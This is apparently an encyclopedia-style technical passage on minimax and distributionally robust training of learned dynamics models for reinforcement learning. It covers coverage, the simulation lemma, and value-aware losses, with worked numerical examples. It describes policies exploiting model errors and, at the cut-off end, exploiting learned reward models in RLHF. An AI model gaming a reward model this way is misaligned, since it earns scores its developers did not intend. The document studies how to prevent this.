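# Minimax and distributionally robust training of dynamics models

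## Learned dynamics models and the data that policies produce

A dynamics model is a function, learned from data, that takes the current state of an environment and an action and gives a probability distribution over the next state. It is also called a transition model, a simulator or a world model. Dynamics models are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Trial and error on real equipment is slow and expensive, so in model-based reinforcement learning the program first learns a model of the environment and then uses it to work out how to act (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

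Dynamics models are usually fitted to be accurate on average over the recorded data. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained inside such a model moves towards the states and actions with the highest predicted reward, where the data may be sparse and the predictions wrong. Minimax training instead considers all the data that a set of policies could produce, and picks the model whose worst error over that data is smallest. Distributionally robust training also minimizes the worst error, but over a set of distributions close to the recorded one.

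### The setting and the usual training objective

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, whose return is the sum of the rewards with later ones shrunk by powers of $\gamma$. The value of the policy is its expected return:

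$$V_\pi(P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, this is also the largest value any policy can have.

The same policy has another value, $V_\pi(\hat P)$, in the learned model $\hat P$. The difference between the two values is the value gap. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proposes a minimax method for shrinking this gap. Most of its analysis treats the reward as known, so only the transitions need to be learned.

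Maximum likelihood training is the ordinary way to learn them. Given $N$ recorded transitions $(s_i, a_i, s_i')$ and a set $\mathcal M$ of candidate models, such as all the settings of a neural network's weights, it solves

$$\min_{\hat P \in \mathcal M}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat P(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i).$$

When there are few states and the candidate models are unrestricted, the solution comes from counting. If a robot pushed a cup 50 times from the same position and the cup fell 10 times, the model gives falling a probability of 0.2. A neural network cannot fit each situation separately because it uses the same parameters for all of them, so improving the fit in one situation can reduce accuracy in another. In these tradeoffs, the formula weights each situation by its frequency, so a situation that makes up 1% of the records gets 1% of the weight.

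### How a policy shapes the data

The policy that collected the records is the behaviour policy. Which situations it met, and how often, follows from its own choices as much as from the environment. The occupancy measure makes this exact. It is the discounted share of time that a policy spends at each state-action pair:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

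The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a pair that a policy reaches after ten steps and then repeats for ever has occupancy $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The value of a policy is its average reward under this measure, multiplied by the effective horizon. (Dann and colleagues leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, which changes the constants in their bounds but not the idea.)

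A new policy has a new occupancy measure, so the model is used on state-action pairs in different proportions from those in the training data, and sometimes on pairs the data do not contain. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Using the model for its purpose, finding a policy better than the old one, violates that assumption.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model learns a false rule from a controller's data. The controller tries to keep a ball near the line $y = 62.5$. Each push $a$ adds to the ball's height, so the next height is $y + a$ plus noise. The controller pushes with a strength of about $(62.5 - y)/15$, so it pushes hard when the ball is far below the line and gently when it is close. At height 2.5 the push is 4 and the ball goes to 6.5;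 at height 47.5 the push is 1 and the ball goes to 48.5. Strong pushes therefore occur with low positions in the data, and the false rule "next height $= 62.5 - 14a$" fits both of these cases as well as the true one. But for a push of 2 at height 47.5, the true rule gives 49.5 and the false one gives 34.5. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained in the ordinary way learned the false association and predicted responses in the wrong direction. Its error was small for the controller that had collected the data and grew as they moved the target line away from 62.5.

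Many robot datasets contain only demonstrations by skilled operators. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes the resulting "success bias", in which a model trained only on successes predicts success for clumsy movements too.

### Density ratio and coverage

The density ratio compares the two distributions at a single pair:

$$w_\pi(s,a) = \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\text{data}}(s,a)}.$$

The coverage constant compares the share of time a policy spends at a state-action pair with that pair's share of the data, and is the largest such ratio over all pairs and all policies of interest. If a pair makes up 1% of the data and a policy spends half its time there, the ratio is 50. The constant is never less than 1, and it is infinite if some policy can reach a pair that is missing from the data. Learning theorists usually call it the concentrability coefficient. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic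 Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the version for all policies from a much weaker requirement, that the data cover only what the optimal policy visits. The weaker requirement is enough to find one good policy, but minimax model training generally needs the stronger one because its guarantee applies to every policy in the set.

The constant can be large even when the data are spread evenly. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, each state-action pair gets one ten-thousandth of the data, so a policy that stays at one pair visits it 10,000 times as often as it appears in the data. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that uniform data satisfy the coverage condition only with a constant that grows with the number of states, which means that learning requires an enormous amount of data. The smallest constant that any data distribution can achieve depends on the environment, and Krishnamurthy,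 Li and Sekhari (2025) call it coverability in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. Even the single-policy version of the constant depends on the visits of an unknown optimal policy, so *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends estimates and surrogates.

### Three distances between predictions

Measuring a model's error at a state-action pair requires a distance between the true and predicted distributions of next states. Suppose a released block stays put with probability 0.9 and slides 5 cm with probability 0.1, while the model predicts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

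Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, $\frac12\sum_{s'} |P(s') - \hat P(s')|$. It always lies between 0 and 1, and here it is 0.2.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the true to the predicted probability, $\sum_{s'} P(s') \log\big(P(s')/\hat P(s')\big)$. Here it is about 0.116. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a next state that can occur. Maximum likelihood training minimises its average over the data, up to a term that does not depend on the model. The total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (0.24 in this case), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation.

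The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here 0.2 of the probability has to move 5 cm, so the distance is 1 cm. If the block slid 50 cm instead, the Wasserstein distance would be 10 cm and the other two numbers would not change. Dann and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance in continuous spaces because it reflects how far off a prediction is. A model that predicts one exact position and misses by a millimetre has total variation 1, the same as a model that misses by a metre, so total variation gives no indication of which way to improve the model.

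Total variation and the Wasserstein distance can also be written as maximization problems. For total variation, each possible next state gets a score between −1 and 1, chosen to maximize the average score of real outcomes minus that of predicted ones. The total variation is half this difference. With scores of +1 for staying put and −1 for sliding, the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, so the total variation is again 0.2. For the Wasserstein distance, the scores can be any size but can change by at most one unit per unit of distance between states, and the maximum difference is itself the Wasserstein distance. A neural network that learns such scores from samples is called a critic, and several of the training methods rely on one.

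### Model exploitation

Suppose a model is exact everywhere except in a region that holds 1% of the data, where its total variation error is 0.8. Its average error over the data is $0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.008$. Under a policy that spends all its time in that region, the average error is 0.8, which is 100 times larger because the policy's density there is 100 times the data's. A second model with an error of 0.01 everywhere has an average error of 0.01 under any policy. A practitioner who selects by average error over the data would pick the first model, even though its error can reach 0.8 under some policies.

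Optimisation draws a policy to the bad region when the model overestimates the chance of success there. Suppose an action in the region reaches the goal with probability 0.1 in reality and 0.9 in the model, while a route elsewhere succeeds with probability 0.6 in both. A policy trained in the model heads for the region, where its predicted success rate is 0.9 and its actual rate is 0.1. This is called model exploitation, in which a policy earns a high return in the model by relying on the model's errors. If the error were reversed, with 0.9 in reality and 0.1 in the model, the policy would avoid the region. The better route would then go unused, and the policy's own experience would never reveal the mistake.

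Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, trace the verb "exploit" in this sense back to 1996 and the set phrase to papers from 2018 and 2019. They also define it more strictly: a model is exploitable if one policy is better than another in reality but worse in the model, as with the two routes above. They prove that this is almost unavoidable when the sets of states and actions are finite. Their theorem covers any set of policies that includes all sufficiently small changes to some policy's action probabilities. Unless the policies in the set are all equally good in reality or all equally good in the model, the model either ranks every pair correctly or reverses at least one. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem. However, the theorem does not show that the reversals are large, and a reversal between two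 policies of almost equal value does little harm. Training can more realistically aim to limit the size of reversals than to prevent them all.

### Compounding error

A second problem, the accumulation of errors over long trajectories, is also often described as model inaccuracy. The model predicts each step from its own previous prediction, so small errors build up. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about 90% of ten-step trajectories are still correct at the end, but only 37% of hundred-step trajectories are. The problem is worse if an error leads to a state unlike any in the data, because the next prediction is then less reliable.

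Compounding error occurs without an optimiser, even when the model simulates the behaviour policy that produced its training data, whereas exploitation can occur in a single step, as in the example with the two routes. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Murphy describes the common practice of starting imagined trajectories from states that really occurred and cutting them off after a few steps, which limits compounding error but does not correct an error in the first step. Some recent video models are trained in ways meant to reduce compounding error. For instance, Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, train their model partly on its own one-step predictions, so that its inputs in training and in use are more alike.

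The two problems do meet in a result of Bhamidipaty and colleagues. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the model's largest total variation error at any state-action pair. No two policies can change places by more than $\varepsilon$ in both the model and reality as long as the effective horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

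For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives 11 steps. Planning over 101 steps with the same tolerance requires reducing $\delta$ to 0.0001, so a horizon roughly nine times longer needs an error a hundred times smaller. The bound is tight, so it cannot be improved in general. Since $\delta$ is the worst error anywhere, a low average error over the data does not guarantee that $\delta$ is small.

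### Three kinds of access to the real environment

The options for dealing with a hidden error depend on the learner's access to the real environment. Access is most restricted when the learner has only a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or a delivery company's logs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes coverage in this case as "inherited, not constructed", since the learner can give some records more weight than others but cannot add any.

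A learner that can run policies is better off because it can send a robot towards states where the model seems unreliable and record what happens. The robot still has to reach those states from an ordinary starting state, which may take many attempts if it requires a long sequence of correct actions.

The most permissive form of data access, which theorists call a generative model, lets the learner choose any state and action and receive a sample of the next state. Chi and colleagues treat it as an idealisation that helps establish the best achievable results, though it does exist where the "real" environment is itself a computer simulation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues study intermediate cases, such as a simulator that can return to any state already visited but cannot jump to a new one. These distinctions are easy to miss in work on minimax training, because a paper may use the true next-state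 distribution at an arbitrary state-action pair in a formula without explaining how to sample from it.

### Where such models are in use

Until recently, most of this work concerned simulated test problems. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to train and evaluate robot policies using video world models, which predict what a robot's camera will show after a given movement.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised a robot's average success over four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *WorldSample* (2026) combines real and imagined practice and reached 82% success over five real tasks, against 56% for HIL-SERL, an established method of learning on the robot. Such results depend on the quality of the model. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), policies improved with a model that tracks the robot's actions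 more faithfully ended 12 to 24 percentage points above policies improved with a rival model, on four real tasks. With 25 trials per success rate, that is a difference of three to six trials on each task, so the agreement across all four is more persuasive than any single result. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains its world model once and keeps it fixed while the policy learns, which gives the policy the most opportunity to exploit the model's errors. Practice in the model, with a correction that reduces the influence of inaccurate imagined trajectories, raised success on a simulated benchmark by 15 points, to 63.7%. The paper finds that these trajectories can bias the policy without such a correction.

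Grading policies inside a learned model is attractive because real trials take hardware and labour. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, ran policies inside a video model and had a second model judge success from the generated video. They found that this preserved the policies' ranking, although contact with objects was hard to simulate. Later papers report very close agreement with reality. Jeon and Ye give a correlation of 0.989, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gives 0.983 for the success rates of six policies over 90 sessions each. In the second study, the model received each policy's sequence of actions at the start, so the policies could not react to the model's mistakes.

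Other tests had worse results. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the models it compared made tasks look easier than they were. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models run at a fast setting ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on the real robot. This reversal is exploitability in the strict sense of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, and it appeared among only three policies, even though no one was searching for it.

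High correlations also depend on which policies were tested. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) concludes that anyone who plans to train policies in a world model should test it under optimisation, with a policy free to find its visual artefacts and impossible contacts.

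## What is minimised and what is maximised

In minimax model training, a learner picks a model $\hat P$ from a set $\mathcal M$, and an adversary then picks the policy, from a set $\Pi$, that makes the model's error largest. In robust policy training, by contrast, the adversary picks the model and the learner picks the policy. The guarantee provided by a small worst-case error depends on whether the error is the prediction loss, the gap between real and predicted returns, or the regret of the plan made in the model.

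### Three objectives

Chen and colleagues use the prediction loss:

$$\min_{\hat P\in\mathcal M}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[-\log \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

This is maximum likelihood training, except that the loss is averaged over the occupancy measure of the policy with the highest loss instead of over the collected data. If that worst loss is close to the lowest possible, the model predicts next states well on the data of every policy in $\Pi$, whatever the reward. An adversary that could pick any distribution would put all its weight on the state-action pair with the largest loss, but a policy usually cannot do that because it has to reach that pair from a starting state.

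Dann and colleagues put the value gap in the formula instead:

$$\min_{\hat P\in\mathcal M}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\big|V_\pi(P)-V_\pi(\hat P)\big|.$$

If the value gap is small, the model can be used to evaluate any policy in $\Pi$, because the policy's return in the model is close to its real return. Unlike the prediction loss, the value gap depends on the reward, so a model error that changes no policy's return does not increase it.

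A practitioner who only wants a good policy may not care about either. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy in the model. Its policy regret is

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V_\pi(P)-V_{\hat\pi}(P),$$

and the learner would like the model that makes this smallest. The maximum is now a benchmark, the best real policy, and no longer an adversary. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, take this as the goal of learning a policy from a fixed dataset. It is hard to train on directly. With a finite set of policies it changes only when the planner's choice changes, so most small adjustments to the model have no effect on it, and computing it requires the value of the best real policy, which nobody knows. Researchers therefore minimise an error that bounds the regret from above.

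### The simulation lemma

The link between prediction errors and values is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. Fix a policy $\pi$ and write $V(s)$ for its value from state $s$ in the real environment and $\hat V(s)$ for its value in the model. Each value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$V(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}V(s')\big],\qquad \hat V(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat V(s')\big].$$

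Subtract the second equation from the first. The rewards cancel, and the difference $\delta(s)=V(s)-\hat V(s)$ is $\gamma$ times the average of $\mathbb E_{P}V(s')-\mathbb E_{\hat P}\hat V(s')$. Adding and subtracting $\mathbb E_{P}\hat V(s')$ splits it in two:

$$\delta(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\,\delta(s')+\epsilon(s,a)\big],\qquad \epsilon(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\hat V(s')-\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat V(s').$$

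The term $\epsilon(s,a)$ is the cost of one wrong prediction, with everything after it valued by the model. The other term is the same difference one step later. Substituting the equation into itself again and again leaves a discounted sum of the $\epsilon$ terms along a real trajectory, which the occupancy measure turns into an average:

$$V_\pi(P)-V_\pi(\hat P)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\big[\epsilon(s,a)\big].$$

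The derivation so far is exact. The occupancy measure is that of the policy in the real environment, and the values inside $\epsilon$ come from the model. Voloshin and colleagues build their loss for fixed datasets on this identity.

The last step bounds $\epsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, values in the model lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the true and predicted distributions differ by a total variation of TV, then a share TV of the probability sits on the wrong next states, and each misplaced unit changes the average value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Hence

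$$\big|V_\pi(P)-V_\pi(\hat P)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

The effective horizon appears twice in the bound, once because a policy can encounter an error at every step and once because a single error can affect all later rewards. An average total variation of 0.01 allows a gap of 0.9 at $\gamma=0.9$, where the largest possible value is 10. At $\gamma=0.99$ it allows a gap of 99 out of 100, which is almost no guarantee.

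Many papers state the lemma with the largest error at any state-action pair in place of the average. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this version is loose when the discount factor is high. The usual proof in effect adds up the errors of successive steps, so that a 1% error per step becomes a 100% error after 100 steps. But the part of the two state distributions that still agrees shrinks by at most 1% each time, which leaves at least 37% in agreement. If $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest total variation error, their exact bound is

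$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta_{\max})}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta_{\max}=0.01$, this bound is 49.75 instead of 99. A two-state environment attains it. The agent never leaves the state it starts in, and its reward per step is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of moving from the first state to the second. The true value of the first state is 100, while its value under the model is 50.25, a difference of 49.75.

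Dann and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the lemma is tight, and conclude that improvements have to come from the training objective. They are right about the version that uses the average error. If the real environment has the 1% slip and the model lacks it, the policy spends only about half its discounted time in the state that gives reward, and the bound is exactly 49.75. Lobel and Parr show that the version that uses the largest error is not tight except when errors are very small.

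*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a variant of the lemma whose bound has one term for the error on the collected data and another for the difference between the new policy and the behaviour policy. Keeping the two policies close keeps the second term small but also reduces the possible improvement. Minimax training changes how the model is trained instead of constraining the policy.

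### Which objective bounds which

Bounding the total variation in the simulation lemma by the KL divergence, and taking the worst policy on both sides, gives

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|V_\pi(P)-V_\pi(\hat P)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\mathbb E_{d_\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)\big]}.$$

A model with a small worst-case KL divergence therefore has a small worst-case value gap. The guaranteed gap scales with the square root of the divergence, so the divergence must fall by a factor of a hundred to cut the guaranteed gap by a factor of ten.

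The value gap in turn bounds policy regret. Let $\pi^*$ be the best real policy and add and subtract the two policies' values in the model:

$$V_{\pi^*}(P)-V_{\hat\pi}(P)=\big[V_{\pi^*}(P)-V_{\pi^*}(\hat P)\big]+\big[V_{\pi^*}(\hat P)-V_{\hat\pi}(\hat P)\big]+\big[V_{\hat\pi}(\hat P)-V_{\hat\pi}(P)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest value in the model. If $\Pi$ contains both policies, each of the other brackets is at most the worst value gap, so the regret is at most twice that gap. Voloshin and colleagues use this argument, as do Lobel and Parr. It also implies that model errors cause regret only if the model undervalues the best policy or overvalues the chosen one.

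The converse of each of these implications is false. Suppose two routes are worth 0.6 and 0.5 in reality and 0.2 and 0.1 in the model. The value gap is 0.4, yet the planner picks the better route and has no regret. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves more generally that an agent choosing among candidate actions picks the best one if every estimated value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth and the best action's value exceeds the second-best's by more than $2\varepsilon$.

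A model can have a zero value gap and still predict badly. If a robot passes a table on the left or the right with equal probability and both ways take equally long, a model that always predicts "left" has a total variation error of 0.5 and a value gap of zero. The KL divergence can be infinite even when the total variation error is tiny, if the model assigns zero probability to a rare event that can occur.

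### The ladder of fidelity criteria

Dann and colleagues arrange the possible meanings of "a good simulator" from the most to the least demanding:

- Trajectory matching: for every policy in $\Pi$, the model and the environment produce nearly the same distribution over whole trajectories of a given length.
- One-step matching: the distributions of the next state nearly agree at the state-action pairs that the relevant policies visit.
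- Policy-value matching: every policy in $\Pi$ has nearly the same value in both.
- Optimal-value matching: the best achievable value is nearly the same in both.

Trajectory matching works for any reward that depends on the trajectory, and Dann and colleagues compare it to a "digital twin". They consider it infeasible in large or continuous state spaces. If the one-step predictions are exactly right everywhere, the trajectories are right too, but small one-step errors compound and can make a long trajectory badly wrong. Conversely, a model can match the trajectories of a single policy and still be wrong wherever that policy never goes.

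Optimal-value matching is too weak to be useful for planning. If two slot machines pay 0.7 and 0.2 on average, a model that swaps these averages has the right optimal value but leads the player to choose the wrong machine. Dann and colleagues choose policy-value matching as the goal and recommend training with a one-step error weighted by the occupancy measures of the policies of interest.

They also state, incorrectly, that a model that gives the right value for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state) must do so for every randomised policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) had already given a three-state counterexample, and there is a simpler one. Let "stop" give a reward of 1 and end the episode, and let "wait" give no reward. In reality a player who waits can choose again, while in the model waiting leads to a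 dead end. Always stopping has value 1 and always waiting has value 0, both in reality and in the model. But a policy that tosses a fair coin at each step has value 0.5 in the model and, at $\gamma=0.9$, 0.91 in reality.

The published proof treats a randomised policy as a mixture of deterministic ones. This is valid within one environment, but the proportions of the mixture depend on the transitions, which differ between the model and the real environment. The mistake is harmless for planning, since Grimm and colleagues prove that a model with the right values for all deterministic policies still leads to an optimal policy. But it matters for evaluation, because an adversary limited to deterministic policies can miss errors in the values of randomised policies, which many reinforcement learning algorithms produce.

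### An example with three actions

A learner must choose one of three actions. Action A succeeds with probability 0.9 and gives a reward of 0.8 if it does, so its expected reward is 0.72. Action B succeeds with probability 0.1 and gives a reward of 1 if it does, so its expected reward is 0.1. Action C always gives a reward of 0.6. The learner knows the reward for each outcome but has to estimate the probabilities of success from data in which 99% of the records concern A and 1% concern B.

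Suppose the model is too simple and has one success probability $q$ for both gambles. Least squares and maximum likelihood both set $q$ to the average success rate in the data, $0.99\times0.9+0.01\times0.1=0.892$. The model is then almost perfect for A and badly wrong for B. Minimax training, with an adversary that can choose A or B, sets $q$ to 0.5, halfway between 0.1 and 0.9. The errors in the table are errors in the probability of success.

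| Model | Predicted pay of A, B, C | Planner's choice | Real average pay | Worst error | Average error on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, $q=0.892$ | 0.714, 0.892, 0.6 | B | 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.016 |
| Minimax, $q=0.5$ | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Separate probabilities for A and B | 0.72, 0.1, 0.6 | A | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax model is 25 times worse on the data, but its plan earns six times as much reward. The model does not find the best action, and no model with a shared probability can, because B gives a higher reward than A for the same chance of success.

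The best model here depends on which of the three objectives is used. The worst prediction error is smallest at $q=0.5$. The worst value gap is smallest at about $q=0.456$, because a mistake about A adds only 0.8 times as much to the gap as a mistake about B. Policy regret is 0.12 for every $q$ below 0.6, since the planner then picks C, and it is the same even for a model in which both gambles always fail.

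Whether minimax training avoids the bad plan also depends on the reward for the third option, C. If that reward were 0.45, the minimax model with $q=0.5$ would lead the planner to B, just as the least-squares model does. The theory allows this because the worst value gap at $q=0.5$ is 0.4, which guarantees only that regret is at most 0.8, and that is more than the best action's reward. Minimax training gives the strongest guarantee that the set of models permits, but if the set is poor, the guarantee can still be too weak to rule out a bad plan.

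If the model has a separate probability for each gamble, the conflict disappears. Given enough records of both, maximum likelihood training finds 0.9 and 0.1, and no other model has a smaller worst error. Ordinary training and minimax training both find the true model when the data cover every relevant pair, the amount of data is unlimited and the candidates include the true model. Minimax training can help only when at least one of these conditions fails, and a lack of data is enough. For example, 100 records would contain about one trial of B, so its estimated probability would be 0 or 1.

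### Why noise attracts the adversary

The log loss has a flaw as a target for an adversary. On average it is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\big[-\log\hat P(s')\big]=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)+H(P).$$

The KL divergence is the part of the loss that a better model could remove. The entropy $H(P)$ measures the randomness of the environment, and no model can reduce it. A fair coin flip has an expected loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$ even if the model predicts its probabilities perfectly. An event that is certain to happen, but to which the model gives a probability of only 0.82, has a loss of 0.198. An adversary that looks for the largest loss therefore trains the learner on the coin, where there is nothing to learn. The model could give the certain event any probability from 0.5 to 1 without changing the worst loss, so correcting that prediction would not improve the objective.

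The weights that Chen and colleagues derive for their training data show this effect. A transition gets more weight when the model and the data disagree about it, and also when the real outcome is more random. The three-action example avoids the problem only because its two gambles are equally noisy, each with an entropy of 0.325.

The remedy is to measure excess loss, which is the loss minus the lowest loss any candidate could achieve on the same distribution. The coin then scores 0 and the certain event 0.198, so the adversary chooses the certain event, where improvement is possible. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) argues for this approach in general prediction problems with a small example. One source of data always produces 0.1, another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the learner must choose a single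 prediction for both, either 0.3 or 0.6.

Predicting 0.3 gives an average squared error of 0.04 on the predictable source and 0.29 on the noisy one. Predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. If the learner minimises the worst raw loss, it picks 0.6, because 0.26 is less than 0.29, even though this greatly increases the error on the predictable source and only slightly reduces it on the noisy one. The largest excess loss is 0.21 for 0.6 and 0.03 for 0.3, so a learner that minimises the worst excess loss picks 0.3, which is also closer overall to the true averages of 0.1 and 0.5.

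Minimising the worst-case excess loss can also select a poor candidate, as Agarwal and Zhang show. Suppose one candidate has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and another has 0.51 and 0.4. The second looks clearly preferable. But if a third candidate has losses of 0 and 1, the excess losses are 0.5 and 0.5 for the first candidate and 0.51 and 0 for the second. The learner therefore selects the first candidate, whose worst excess loss is 0.01 lower, even though its loss on the second distribution is 0.9 rather than 0.4. This happens because excess loss on the first distribution is measured against a candidate that nobody would use.

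The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, and the learner has to estimate it separately for each distribution. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and Tu, 2023) does this while solving the minimax problem, and proves bounds on the estimation errors. The method suits a list of distributions that the learner can sample from. In model learning, each policy in $\Pi$ has its own distribution, so there are often infinitely many, and the learner has no samples from most of them.

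Total variation, the Wasserstein distance and the value gap need no such correction when the candidates include the true model, because all three are zero for a perfect model however random the environment is.

### Noise that has no effect on reward

Randomness can also waste the model's capacity. Dann and colleagues describe an environment with a television showing static in the background. To achieve a small prediction loss, a model has to reproduce the statistics of the static, which don't affect any policy's return. A model that leaves the static out still has a value gap of zero. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that when part of the state never affects any value, a model can give that part arbitrary dynamics and still have the right values for all policies. This freedom lasts only as long as the reward stays the same, so an objective that also took the worst case over reward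 functions would remove it.

Dann and colleagues conclude from the television example that, when no candidate matches the real environment, minimax training can produce a far smaller worst value gap than maximum likelihood training. In their argument, a deterministic model can capture either the relevant movement or some of the static. The argument works if the learner minimises the value gap itself, but not if it minimises total variation, which they name as an example of the minimax objective and use in one of their algorithms. Suppose the screen shows one of 1,000 equally likely pictures. A deterministic model that predicts the robot's movement perfectly still gets the whole next state right only one time in 1,000, so its total variation error is 0.999. If it also gets the movement wrong, the error is 1, so the learner gains almost nothing by modelling the movement correctly.

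### Value-aware model learning

The idea of weighing errors by their effect on values is older than the minimax objective over policies. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call the log loss "an overkill" because it takes no account of the decision problem that the model is for. Their loss is based on the same one-step quantity as the simulation lemma, the difference between the average value of the real next state and that of the predicted one. The difficulty, as *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, is that the value function is not known while the model is still being learned. Farahmand and colleagues therefore take the worst function in a set $\mathcal V$:

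$$\min_{\hat P\in\mathcal M}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_{\text{data}}}\Big[\sup_{V\in\mathcal V}\big|\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}V(s')-\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}V(s')\big|^2\Big].$$

A later version instead uses the current estimate of the value function and alternates between updating the model and updating the estimate. According to *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025), a perfect score in this version means that the model can replace the real environment when the program updates its value estimates.

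If $\mathcal V$ is the set of functions that defines the Wasserstein distance, the supremum is the square of that distance. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) concludes that minimising one is the same as minimising the other. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that for a smaller set of functions, the Wasserstein distance gives only an upper bound on the supremum. Training on this distance is then safe but penalises some errors that make no difference under any value function in the set.

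Value-aware learning takes the worst case over value functions but still averages over the collected data, and Voloshin and colleagues criticise it for ignoring the shift to a new policy's distribution. In the three-action example, the squared errors are still weighted by the 99 to 1 split of the data, so weighting them by the payoffs of 0.8 and 1 as well moves the shared probability only from 0.892 to 0.888, and the planner still picks B.

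In related work, *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes treating two models as interchangeable if they have the same effect on the policies and functions that a planner will use. Grimm and colleagues narrow this criterion to the policies' own values, which is policy-value matching with no tolerance for error. They argue that MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari games, in effect minimises an upper bound on an error of this kind.

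### Learned reward models

Dann and colleagues extend the objective to cases where the reward is learned as well. The main application they have in mind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model $\hat r$ to people's preferences and then train a policy to score highly on it. A policy can exploit errors in the reward model just as it can exploit errors in a dynamics model, and the proposed remedy has the same form, with $V_\pi(r)$ now standing for the policy's value under reward $r$:

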